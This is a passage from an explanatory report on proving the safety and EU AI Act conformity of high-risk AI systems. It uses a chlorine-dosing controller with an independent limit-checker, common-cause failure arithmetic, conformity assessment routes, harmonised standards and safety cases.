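Now suppose that 10 per cent of the AI's errors have a cause that also defeats the checker. River sludge might coat both chlorine probes, for example, so that both read too low. The AI then raises the dose, and the checker's reading stays within its limits. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In a million decisions, the AI makes 1,000 dangerous errors. The shared cause carries 100 of them past the checker, and the checker misses nine of the other 900 for unrelated reasons. The rate for the whole system becomes

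0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109,

or about 1.09 in 10,000. That is roughly one dangerous dose a year, eleven times as many as with independent failures. A better checker would hardly help. Even if it missed nothing except the errors with the shared cause, the rate would only fall to 1 in 10,000. Halving the share of common-cause errors to 5 per cent would cut the rate by 45 per cent.

The 3/n arithmetic for failure-free tests gives the evidence that each figure needs, at 95 per cent confidence.

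| Claim | Failure-free trials needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI errs dangerously at most once in 1,000 decisions | 2,995 decisions | 125 days at one an hour |
| The checker misses at most one dangerous dose in 100 | 299 staged doses | 5 hours at one a minute |
| A dangerous dose passes both at most 1.09 times in 10,000 decisions | About 27,500 decisions | Just over 3 years at one an hour |
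| A dangerous dose passes both at most once in 100,000 decisions | About 299,600 decisions | 34 years at one an hour |

Testing the AI and the checker separately takes about four months and seems to support a figure that would take 34 years to test directly, although the confidence that both bounds hold is only about 90 per cent. The whole saving depends on the assumption that the two fail independently. To test that assumption, the engineers have to give the checker errors that the AI really makes, because staged errors may not share a cause with the checker's failures. Showing that the checker misses at most one in 100 real errors takes 299 of them, and an AI that errs once in 1,000 decisions needs about 299,000 decisions to produce that many, which again takes 34 years. A better AI would take even longer because it makes errors less often.

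The engineers can speed this up by replaying ten years of hourly river data, which a computer can process quickly. But if the AI's errors cluster in storms and the records contain 40 storms, the engineers have closer to 40 independent trials than 87,600. In practice, they usually estimate the share of common-cause failures, known as the beta factor, by listing what the two protections have in common, and then remove what they can. The utility could give the checker a different type of probe, a separate power supply, and limits derived from chemistry instead of past doses. These changes make independence more plausible, but the engineers still have no measurement of it.

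### Whether the controller is a "safety component"

In the water supply, the AI Act's detailed requirements apply only to AI that serves as a "safety component", a term the EU redefined in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the new definition. It covers components whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, and components whose failure endangers people or property. The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds that the provider determines the intended purpose, and that a system intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation has no safety function.

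A provider could therefore try to avoid the requirements by marketing the dosing controller as a way to save chlorine, but this should not be enough, because the second half of the definition does not depend on purpose. A new Article 6(1b) also confirms that a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. But the text does not specify whether to assume that the checker and the backup still work when the system fails. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) advise taking into account any redundant or backup system that could prevent the harm. On a generous reading, good protection takes a provider's AI out of the high-risk category, and the provider no longer has to meet the requirements on training data, logs or instructions.

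The Commission's draft supports arguments both for and against classifying a controller that sets the chlorine dose in water as high-risk. A tool that predicts maintenance for gas pipelines is not high-risk, partly because the existing safety systems work independently of it. An AI system that detects heavy objects on vulnerable bridges is high-risk, although operators can manage the bridge without it. For water, the Commission includes an AI pressure sensor and a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. It would be odd to include those and leave out the chlorine controller. However, the draft ties safety components to the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and too much chlorine can harm people without damaging a pipe.

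The draft dates from May 2026, before the amendment, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the final version is due by the end of the year. If the final version keeps the advice on backups, a provider that relies on it should have to produce evidence about common causes of failure. A backup may stay idle only because sludge has misled both the AI and the checker, and that would be a poor reason to lift the requirements.

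The same controller can also be high-risk in one town but not in the next, because the draft classifies it as high-risk only if a member state has designated the utility as a critical entity. A wrong dose is just as dangerous to the customers of a utility without that status. The European Commission points out that a designated utility can require compliance in its purchasing terms without revealing its status.

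According to the European Parliament, the requirements apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. The new provisions that narrow the term, including an explicit exclusion for optimisation, apply only from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. During the eight months in between, a provider seeking the exclusion would have to argue for it from the definition and the preamble.

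AI in machinery is regulated differently. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment moved the Machinery Regulation to another section of the Act's Annex I. Articles 9 to 15 no longer apply directly to products in that section, so the camera above the factory press would fall mainly under machinery law. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft guidelines also treat the Act's definition as independent of how other EU product laws define the same term. An engineer who has classified a component under one law therefore has to classify it again under the other.

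### The waterworks under Articles 9 to 15

If the controller is high-risk, its provider has to meet all the following requirements. The table shows how much the protective architecture helps with each.

| Requirement | What the architecture contributes | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9(5): reduce risks until the residual risk is acceptable | The checker, the backup and the small pump make dangerous doses rarer | Strong |
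| Article 9(6) and (8): test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand | Each protection has a measurable failure rate, but the provider must still choose the thresholds and test the AI | Partial |
| Article 10: govern the training, validation and testing data | Nothing | None |
| Article 11: keep technical documentation | The design description and test reports fill part of the file | Partial |
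| Article 12: record events automatically | The checker can record each intervention, but not the errors it misses | Partial |
| Article 13: give deployers, such as the utility, the information they need | Nothing | None |
| Article 14(4)(a) to (c): enable overseers to understand the system, resist over-reliance and interpret its output | Alarms point to some anomalies, but may encourage over-reliance | Partial |
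| Article 14(4)(d) and (e): enable overseers to override the system or stop it in a safe state | The backup keeps disinfecting the water when an operator stops the AI | Strong |
| Article 15(1) and (3): achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it | Nothing, since the AI is no more accurate than before | None |
| Article 15(4): be resilient to errors and faults | The article names redundancy, backups and fail-safe plans as possible solutions | Strong |
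| Article 15(5): resist attacks | A separate checker limits an attacker who controls only the AI | Partial |

How well a protective architecture supports compliance with Article 9 depends on the order in which the provider addresses risks. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible", and then control those it cannot eliminate. A provider that puts a carelessly trained AI behind a good checker may have skipped the first step, even if the residual risk is low. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. A chlorine limit that is safe for healthy adults could still harm children, as early air bags did.

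The backup matters more for Article 14 than the stop button. If the waterworks had only the AI controller, pressing the button would stop disinfection, and the operator would have to choose between a faulty dose and none. With the conventional controller as a backup, the operator can stop the AI safely. The backup may also make over-reliance more likely, because people who expect the checker to catch mistakes have less reason to look for them.

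Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" and mentions redundancy as one way to achieve this. It sets no failure rate and does not require backups to be independent. A provider could therefore cite the same checker and backup whether its waterworks system lets through one dangerous dose in 100,000 or eleven. The provider has to account for that difference under Article 9, when it judges the overall residual risk. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that residual risk and reasonableness, concepts from the theory of risk regulation, can clarify how to interpret the Act. For the waterworks, a reasonable judgement would at least have to include an estimate of common-cause failures.

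The architecture only partly covers logging. The checker records the doses it stops, but an unsafe dose that gets past both the AI and the checker appears in the log as a normal one. The utility can find such doses only by comparing the log with an independent measurement, such as a laboratory test of the water in the storage tank.

The failure calculation also doesn't hold against an attacker. The two rates cover only accidental failures, but someone who has broken into the plant's network can manipulate the AI and change the checker's limits on the same day. Separate hardware helps only if the attacker cannot reach both the AI and the checker.

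Articles 10 and 13 show most clearly how safety and compliance can differ. If the AI's training data contained no storms, the data would probably not be "sufficiently representative", and the provider would breach Article 10 even if the checker caught every resulting error. Article 13 requires the provider to state what maintenance is necessary and how often the utility must carry it out. The architecture does not help meet this requirement, but it depends on the provider meeting it, because a utility that does not know how often to clean the probes will create the common cause itself.

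### What published mappings check

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks the Act's obligations down into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification activities. It classifies 53 of the activities as controls, which cover documents, processes and organisational safeguards, and 13 as tests, which examine how the system behaves.

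All seven activities for human oversight are controls, including the one confirming that an operator can take over at any time. For backups, an assessor checks that redundant components exist. At the waterworks, an assessor could therefore tick off the stop button and the conventional controller without learning how often they work. One of the tests involves deliberately injecting faults, which could activate the backup, but the assessor only checks whether somebody has carried out that test.

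Buscemi and colleagues deliberately leave out functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508 because these belong to particular sectors or applications. This is reasonable for a general framework, but it excludes the standards in which engineers would look for methods to deal with common-cause failures. Buscemi and colleagues do not claim that their framework is exhaustive, and they invite sectors to extend it, so a version for waterworks could add these standards.

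A case study with the Swedish truck maker Scania includes a protective architecture in which an AI system looks for cyberattacks in a vehicle's internal network. A simpler rule-based guard or human-supervised monitoring is meant to take over if the AI model fails or its confidence drops. This resembles the Simplex pattern, but the handover depends partly on the AI's own confidence, so a model that is confidently wrong would not hand over control. The limit-checker at the waterworks is better in this respect because it has its own probe and does not depend on the AI's confidence.

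Other mappings start from measurement or from argument. In *Navigating the EU AI Act*, Kelly, Zafar and colleagues (2024) link the Act's requirements to product quality attributes, which they aim to refine into measurable characteristics. They work through an example from a car maker's supply chain. This approach emphasizes measurement more than a list of controls does, but measuring a single component cannot reveal a cause of failure that it shares with another.

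*A GSN-based Requirement Analysis of the EU AI Regulation*, a conference paper by Matsuno that Lee and colleagues cite, applies Goal Structuring Notation to the Act. The notation can show a weakness that is easy to miss in a checklist. For the waterworks, the top goal could be that the system is as resilient as possible to errors. The goals below it would cover the AI, the checker and the backup, each with its test report, and a further goal would be that no single cause defeats both the AI and the checker. If the provider has no evidence for that further goal, the diagram shows a gap. A checklist with one line for each component can be complete without anyone noticing the problem.

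### Where the mapping fails for generative systems

The water example suits the Act because a dose is a number. The checker can compare it with a limit, and a chemist can determine whether it was dangerous. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) identifies seven gaps that appear when providers apply Articles 8 to 15 to systems that generate text. Several directly affect protective architectures. The same request can produce different answers, and the range of possible answers is unlimited, so there is no obvious way to measure an "appropriate" level of robustness. An AI agent that retrieves information, scores a risk and makes a recommendation in under two seconds leaves a person no time to intervene. A model may also acquire abilities that nobody foresaw, so the hazard analysis does not cover them.

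Updates can also make an assessment out of date. Paul and Nandy describe a chatbot that gives credit advice using a collection of documents. Three weeks after its assessment, the company rebuilds the collection, and the share of invented answers rises from 4 to 9 per cent. The model itself has not changed, so in their reading the update is not a "substantial modification" that would require a new assessment. The example is illustrative, but this kind of change is realistic, and it would also undermine any test of a checker on the old answers.

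The proposed solution turns the requirements into 43 automatic checks that run before and during use. The provider must declare and justify every threshold. Irreversible actions wait for a person's approval, reversible actions with moderate risk go ahead and are reviewed by a person later, and a person reviews a sample of the rest. In trials on two company systems, the checks found everything that a manual expert audit had found, with about 75 per cent less labour. Two systems is a small sample, and agreement with an auditor is evidence about compliance more than about safety. The provider also derives the robustness threshold from its own baseline and a minimum based on the state of the art, so the threshold will be low if the whole field performs badly.

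Suppose the utility adds a language model that advises its operators. If the model recommends a dose of 6 milligrams per litre and an operator enters it, the limit-checker blocks it as excessive. The limit-checker can't block a recommendation to skip tonight's laboratory test, however, because no limit applies to it. The utility could use a second language model to review the advice, but two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. If half of the first model's errors also got past the second, the review could at most halve the error rate. Protective architectures therefore work best for generative systems when the model can act only through a narrow interface, such as a pump or a short list of permitted commands.

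### What the technical safety standards accept

Classical functional-safety standards start from a specification, but no specification states an AI component's correct output for every input. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) call this the semantic gap in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*. The Simplex pattern partly avoids this gap by moving the safety requirement to a component that has a specification. Nobody can specify the right dose for every state of the river, but "switch to the backup above 2.5 milligrams" is a complete specification for the checker.

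ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, is compatible with this approach. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that engineers can develop under existing functional-safety standards, technology that needs additional measures, and technology for which no known measures are sufficient. It also distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that only influences one. At the waterworks, the checker and the backup perform the safety function, and the AI influences it because each of its errors puts a demand on the checker. The checker contains no AI, so engineers can develop it under IEC 61508.

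Locherer and colleagues write that TR 5469, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for road vehicles, all mandate an assurance argument, their term for a safety case. TR 5469 cannot mandate one, because ISO's technical reports give information and cannot impose requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can impose them. None of these documents is a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following them does not by itself establish compliance.

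UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, was written mainly for driverless vehicles, so a water engineer could only borrow ideas from it. It allows any design for which the developer can present a sound safety case, and prescribes no architecture or failure rate. A limit-checker with a backup would therefore be acceptable in principle, but the safety case would have to include the argument for their independence.

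Locherer and colleagues want assessors to judge such a case by examining its claims, arguments and evidence in isolation, without testing the complete system. They call this kind of argument the missing link to certification, but report that no concrete, systematic approach for AI has yet gained acceptance among notified bodies, the independent organisations that carry out conformity assessments. Examining each piece in isolation is risky because the AI and the checker could both have flawless test reports and still fail together when sludge covers both probes. The method therefore works only if the case includes a separate claim, with its own evidence, that the AI and the checker are independent of each other.

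Some of that evidence can come from operation. Locherer and colleagues recommend safety performance indicators, which monitor whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For a system that detects people, an indicator might raise an alert after five missed detections in a row. The waterworks could count the dangerous doses that laboratory tests find in the storage tank and that both the AI and the checker let through. If the AI and the checker fail independently at the assumed rates, the chance of two or more such doses in one year is about 1 in 280. If they share 10 per cent of their causes of failure, it is about 1 in 4. Two findings in a year would therefore be strong evidence against independence, available decades before a direct test could have confirmed the original figure.

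## What counts as proof of conformity under the EU AI Act

Before a provider can sell an AI system in the EU that the AI Act classes as high-risk, it must put its evidence through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE marking. Good test results, a well-protected design and a careful safety case are not enough without these steps. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out the assessment itself, and nobody outside the company has to look at the evidence before the first sale.

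### From technical file to CE marking

The program that ranks job applicants is a typical high-risk system. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, along with others such as credit scoring, school admissions and policing. An Annex III system is exempt from the requirements if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only sorts incoming documents. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which include programs that score applicants. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see them.

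The provider of the ranking program then compiles the technical file that Article 11 requires to demonstrate compliance. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. The file describes the program's purpose, its main design choices and the assumptions behind them, where the training data came from, and how recruiters can oversee the program. It contains test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It gives the program's accuracy for particular groups of people and explains why the chosen metrics suit the task. It also covers risk management and the plan for monitoring the program after sale. It lists the harmonised standards the provider has applied or, if the provider has applied none, describes in detail what the provider did instead.

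Annex IV does not explicitly require the argument that a safety case would add. A provider could supply every item on the list without explaining why, for example, 94 per cent accuracy is enough.

The ranking program goes through internal control, the Annex VI procedure in which the provider makes three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system, the procedures and responsibilities through which it controls its work, complies with Article 17. It examines the technical file to assess whether the program meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. It also verifies that its staff designed the program, and monitor it, as the file describes. Only this last check explicitly compares the documents with what people in the company do.

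The provider then signs the EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for compliance. It also attaches the CE marking and registers the program in the EU database. It must keep the file and the declaration for ten years. No authority approves any of these steps. After the sale, the provider must monitor the program and report serious incidents, and the market surveillance authority can demand the file. If the provider later substantially modifies the program, it must repeat the assessment.

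### Which systems need an outside assessor

Biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that may need assessment by a notified body. They identify people at a distance, categorise them by bodily features, or infer their emotions. The provider can choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the technical rules that the European Commission can write when standards are missing. If neither exists, or if the provider has applied them only in part, a notified body must assess the system under Annex VII. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

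Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses more than the provider's documentation. It approves the quality management system and audits it periodically. It examines the technical documentation and, where necessary, can inspect the training and test data. It can require further tests, and must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. Under the amending regulation of July 2026, the Commission becomes responsible for this assessment when a biometric system runs on the provider's own general-purpose AI model. The Commission then delegates the work to a notified body, which the provider pays.

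AI in regulated products follows a different path, and the 2026 amendments changed much of it.

| System | How the provider proves conformity | Outside assessor before sale | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant-ranking program, or the waterworks controller if it is high-risk | Internal control under Annex VI | No | 2 December 2027 |
| System that recognises faces in a crowd | Annex VI if the provider has applied standards for all the requirements, otherwise Annex VII | Yes, unless such standards exist | 2 December 2027 |
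| AI safety component in a toy, lift or medical device | The procedure in the law for that product, with Articles 8 to 15 added | Depends on the product law | 2 August 2028 |
| Camera above the factory press | Machinery law, with AI requirements that the Commission must add | Depends on machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety component in an aircraft | Aviation law, whose authors must take Articles 8 to 15 into account | Depends on aviation law | No single date |

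For the toy, the lift and the medical device, the provider goes through one assessment that covers both laws. The amended Article 43(3) also requires this assessment to include the quality management system. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has followed harmonised standards for the product. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. If any of those requirements is not covered, it must use a notified body.

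Notified bodies that already assess a product under the law covering that product may also assess the AI in it, if their competence and independence have passed certain checks. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The preamble describes the power to assess the AI as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. Taken literally, this would end the power about six months before the requirements for these products start to apply. Treating January 2028 as a deadline only for the application makes more sense and is closer to the wording of the article.

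The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and the Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. If the Commission is late, only the general requirements of machinery law will apply to the press camera. These already require a notified body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, although lawyers can dispute whether a model that stops learning before sale counts. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, a machine that follows the AI Act's cited standards will also have a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation.

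Aviation keeps its own approval system. The Commission already had to take the AI Act's requirements into account when writing some aviation rules on AI safety components, and the amendments extend that duty. The requirements will therefore reach aircraft manufacturers only as aviation rules adopt them, and "taking into account" leaves the Commission considerable freedom.

The requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026. The amending regulation attributes the delay to standards and national authorities not being ready in time. It also lets a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit before the starting date keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. A ranking program first sold in November 2027 would need no conformity assessment, while an identical one first sold in January 2028 would. Systems intended for public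 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### What a cited standard proves

The requirements in Articles 8 to 15 mostly specify a result but not how to achieve it. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure or method of measurement. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The Commission requests them, and two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, draft them in a joint committee called JTC 21. The Commission then reviews each standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

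Only this citation gives a standard its legal effect. A provider that followed a published but uncited standard would have to explain why its work satisfies the law. After citation, the presumption of conformity applies. If the Lisbon authority doubts that the ranking program meets a requirement the standard covers, the provider only has to show that it followed the standard. The authority then has to show that the program fails the requirement anyway.

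Article 40 limits the presumption of conformity to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", and the European Commission repeats this limit in its request to the standards bodies. A standard on data quality, for example, could not support a presumption about human oversight. A provider that applies only part of a standard gets the presumption, at most, for the requirements that part covers.

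An authority can overcome the presumption by showing either that the provider did not follow the standard, so the presumption never applied, or that the system breaches the Act even though the provider followed the standard. In the second case, the standard itself may be at fault, and the Act requires national authorities to report whether it is. According to the preamble to the European Union's 2008 decision on the marketing of products, member states and the Commission should be able to object to a standard that does not entirely satisfy the law. The Commission can then decline to cite the standard, cite it with a restriction, or withdraw the citation. Withdrawal removes the presumption for everyone who relied on the standard.

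The amending regulation also repeats a rule from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the cybersecurity requirements of that act and its declaration under the act covers them. The accuracy and robustness parts of Article 15 still need their own evidence.

### EN 18286 and the order of the standards

In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written for the AI Act. EN 18286:2026 sets requirements for a provider's quality management system and is not specific to any sector. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision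 (EU) 2026/2274. Providers that followed the standard before that date could not rely on a presumption of conformity, even though the work was the same.

*prEN 18286* (2025), the CEN-CENELEC draft that went out for comment, defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements. According to a note, these include the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, includes customer expectations in its definition of quality. In the draft, a quality objective is a measurable goal for meeting regulatory requirements consistently. A company could therefore satisfy the draft's definition with a hiring program that recruiters find useless. More importantly for safety, the definition excludes any risk that the law does not cover.

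Each harmonised standard for an EU law has an Annex ZA, which matches the standard's clauses with the legal provisions they are meant to cover. Providers use it to find out how far the presumption of conformity extends. Its claims of coverage are credible only as far as the clauses support them. In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the clauses closely follow the thirteen elements of a quality management system in Article 17. The draft leaves most of the substance of Articles 9 to 15 to other standards and describes their relationship to EN 18286 in a separate annex.

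| Provision | What the draft's clauses address | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17, quality management | Compliance strategy, responsibilities, records, supply chain, monitoring, incident reports | How well staff carry out the procedures |
| Article 9, risk management | A process for addressing risks | Which residual risk is acceptable |
| Article 10, data | A process for managing data | How representative the data must be |
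| Article 15, accuracy and robustness | Verification and validation as stages of development | Which metric to use, and what result is good enough |

The legal basis for the Article 17 presumption also has a weak point. Article 40(1) attaches the presumption to the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act (Articles 8 to 15) and to certain duties for general-purpose AI models, but Article 17 is in Section 3. According to the draft standard, the Act's "essential requirements", which its Annex ZA is supposed to cover, are those in Section 2. A strict reader could conclude that a standard on Article 17 creates no presumption. The 2026 amendments make this reading less plausible because a new paragraph in Article 40(2) refers to a presumption for both sections. A court would probably accept the presumption, but some doubt remains because the legislature did not also amend Article 40(1).

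CEN-CENELEC had not yet published its standards on risk management (prEN 18228) or on accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) when it announced EN 18286 as the first AI Act standard. Both were still drafts, as the prefix "prEN" indicates. A draft creates no presumption of conformity, so providers can use it as a guide to what experts consider good practice, but authorities don't have to defer to it.

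Publishing the process standard first makes sense because a provider needs procedures for recording tests and approving changes before it starts to produce evidence, and it can rarely reconstruct missing records later. Quality management is also similar across sectors, so a committee can agree on it more easily than on an acceptable error rate.

The process standard, EN 18286, however, does little by itself to change which conformity assessment route a provider must follow. The ranking program goes through internal control with or without it. The provider of a face-recognition system still needs a notified body because EN 18286 does not cover the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. For the same reason, a toy manufacturer with high-risk AI in its product cannot use the standard to avoid one. If the other standards are not cited by the starting dates and the Commission has adopted no common specifications,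 far more providers will need notified bodies than the legislature intended.

A process standard can also make weak evidence look official. Suppose that the ranking program wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified German applicants and 18 per cent of qualified Portuguese ones. If 5,000 qualified Portuguese applicants encounter the program each year, it wrongly rejects 400 more of them than it would at the German rate. The program fails if the provider accepts a gap of up to 5 percentage points, but passes if the limit is 10. A provider could choose a metric, justify either limit in advance, run the test and file a signed report, and an auditor of its procedures might find nothing wrong.

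The size of the test also matters. If the second provider tested only 50 qualified Portuguese applicants and the program rejected nine, the measured rate would be 18 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 29 per cent. The provider would need about 630 applicants to reduce the margin of error to 3 percentage points. A quality management standard for all sectors cannot sensibly prescribe a sample size or a margin of error, but a standard on accuracy could at least require providers to report the margin of error.

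### Proving conformity with a safety case

Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a provider may use its own safety case instead. Providers have had little choice but to do so for Articles 9 to 15 so far. If a provider has applied no harmonised standards, Annex IV requires a detailed description of the solutions it adopted to meet the requirements, along with any other standards it used. Article 17 requires the quality management system to specify how the provider will comply where harmonised standards do not cover all the requirements. The provider must also give an authority the information needed to demonstrate conformity on a reasoned request. Without a presumption of conformity, the provider therefore has to supply its reasoning as well as its results.

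A safety case written for engineers needs several changes before it can show conformity with the Act. Its top claim might be that the ranking program is acceptably safe for shortlisting job applicants in the EU. No article of the Act contains that claim, so the provider has to add a claim for each requirement and link evidence to each one. The case must also cover harms to fundamental rights, and duties such as keeping logs and writing instructions for recruiters, even if they don't reduce risk in this particular system.

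Comparative arguments do not address every requirement. For example, a provider may be able to show that the program treats Portuguese applicants more fairly than the recruiters it replaces. This is useful evidence about the residual risk under Article 9, but it does not show that the training data were sufficiently representative. Article 10 requires representative data regardless of how the recruiters performed.

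Where the Commission has adopted common specifications, a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution meets the requirements at least as well. Article 40 contains no such test for harmonised standards. An authority will probably still compare a safety case with the cited standard, because the standard is the only official account of what the requirement means in detail. A provider would do well to include this comparison in its safety case and explain every departure.

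For biometric systems, the choice also affects who assesses the system. A provider that departs from the standards must have its system reviewed by an outside assessor, called a notified body, while the provider of the ranking program can use a safety case and still assess itself. Outside review is sensible when the argument for a system is unusual, so it is odd that a ranking program with an equally unusual argument gets none.

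A provider can also combine the two approaches by following EN 18286 for its procedures and arguing the rest in a safety case. Following the standard helps an assessor trace which model version a test report refers to and who approved a change, and the provider uses the safety case to explain why the results are good enough.

### The dispute over standards as proof

Supporters of harmonised standards value them because outsiders can check whether a company followed them. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), EN 18286 turns legal requirements into practical processes that people can verify, which should better protect consumers against unsafe or unfair AI. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to the standard from the beginning. An authority examining fifty ranking programs will work faster if all the providers organise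 their records in the same way. Small companies can also follow a published method instead of paying lawyers to interpret the word "appropriate".

These advantages depend on what the standard makes comparable. Two providers that follow EN 18286 will have comparable procedures, but their error rates may differ by a factor of ten. The lack of thresholds is therefore a strong objection to a process standard, but a weaker one to a standard on substance. An accuracy standard, for example, could specify how to define an error, which groups to test and how to report uncertainty without setting a universal threshold. A single threshold for every use would make little sense, because failing to detect a hand under a press does very different harm from ranking an application badly.

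Compliance with fundamental rights is harder to prove. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* notes that the EU had never used harmonised standards and the CE marking to attest to it. A laboratory can measure whether a toy releases too much nickel, but whether a ranking program discriminates depends partly on whether a difference in treatment has a legitimate reason, and a court may be able to decide that only after weighing the facts of the case. A standard can require a provider to look for such differences, but it cannot settle every dispute about them in advance.

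The draft of EN 18286 takes its definition of verification from the risk management draft, with a note on how a provider can check its control of risks to fundamental rights. The provider can consult people whom the system may affect, test it in real conditions, ask independent experts from several fields, or consult the public bodies that enforce these rights. This is sound advice, partly because the people consulted may notice harms that engineers miss. But the note only lists possibilities, and the draft's annex on consultation is informative, which means that it adds no requirements. A provider therefore cannot claim much about fundamental rights merely by following the standard.

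Critics also object to how the standards are developed. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* summarises a civil society organisation's complaint that the standards bodies need not disclose who works on the standards and do not publish the minutes of their meetings. The complainant also accused the Commission of failing to ensure a balanced representation of interests. These objections matter more than they would for an ordinary industry standard because these standards shift the burden of proof in public law.

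European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, opened an inquiry in September 2025. She wrote to the Commission's president that the Commission's reply and internal documents had clarified how it monitors the process and how its officials take part in JTC 21 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). Her decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also noted its work to involve more of civil society.

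Two days later, the European Ombudsman's announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), emphasised her suggestions for more openness. Critics can fairly cite these suggestions, but they cannot cite the decision as a finding that the Commission broke the rules. The decision also does not show that the standards are good, because Anjinho examined how the Commission oversees private organisations, and a properly overseen committee can still write a weak standard.

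In March 2024, in a case about standards for toys, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The judgment helps outsiders who want to read the finished standards, but it doesn't show who proposed a clause or which stricter version the committee rejected. Publishing the committee's minutes would provide that information.

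### When a compliant system still presents a risk

A presumption of conformity does not protect a provider under Article 82, the procedure for compliant systems that are still dangerous. Suppose the ranking program's provider followed all the applicable standards and trained the program on data that represented Portuguese applicants well. A year later, Portuguese universities rename many evening degrees. The program does not recognise the new titles and ranks these graduates lower. Most of them are women who studied while raising children. The provider monitors results by nationality, as planned, and so does not detect the problem.

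If the Lisbon authority has sufficient reason to suspect a risk, it evaluates whether the program complies. If it finds a breach, it uses the ordinary procedure for non-compliant systems. If it finds no breach but concludes that the program still endangers fundamental rights, it must consult the public body that protects those rights and then set the provider a deadline for removing the risk. It must immediately inform the Commission and the other member states about the program, its supply chain, the nature of the risk and the measures taken. The Commission consults the provider and the member state before ruling on the measures, and it can propose others.

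A system can meet Article 9, which requires its residual risk to be acceptable, and still be found to present a risk under Article 82. This can happen because the provider judges the risk from what it knows and can reasonably foresee, while the authority may have seen what happened in use. Article 9 also leaves out risks that the provider cannot reasonably reduce, which may include dangers from how several employers use the same program.

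The authority still needs a standard for what counts as a risk, and the AI Act uses the definition in the EU's market surveillance regulation. Under that definition, a product presents a risk if it could cause harm beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for its intended purpose and in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. This closely resembles the top claim of a safety case. The authority has to establish that the harm exceeds this level, and a certificate for the provider's procedures would do little to refute that finding. A provider with a safety case could respond with its estimate of how often the program wrongly rejects qualified applicants, the evidence for that estimate and its reasons for considering the rate acceptable. In the case of the evening graduates, the authority would also be able to see from the same document which assumption had failed.

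## Approving driverless vehicles on a safety case

The AI Act allows a provider to use a safety case to make its argument but doesn't require one. Vehicle regulators have begun to require one. California did so on 28 April 2026, in new rules for driverless vehicles. On 24 June, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on technical vehicle rules, adopted two sets of rules that make the safety case the main evidence.

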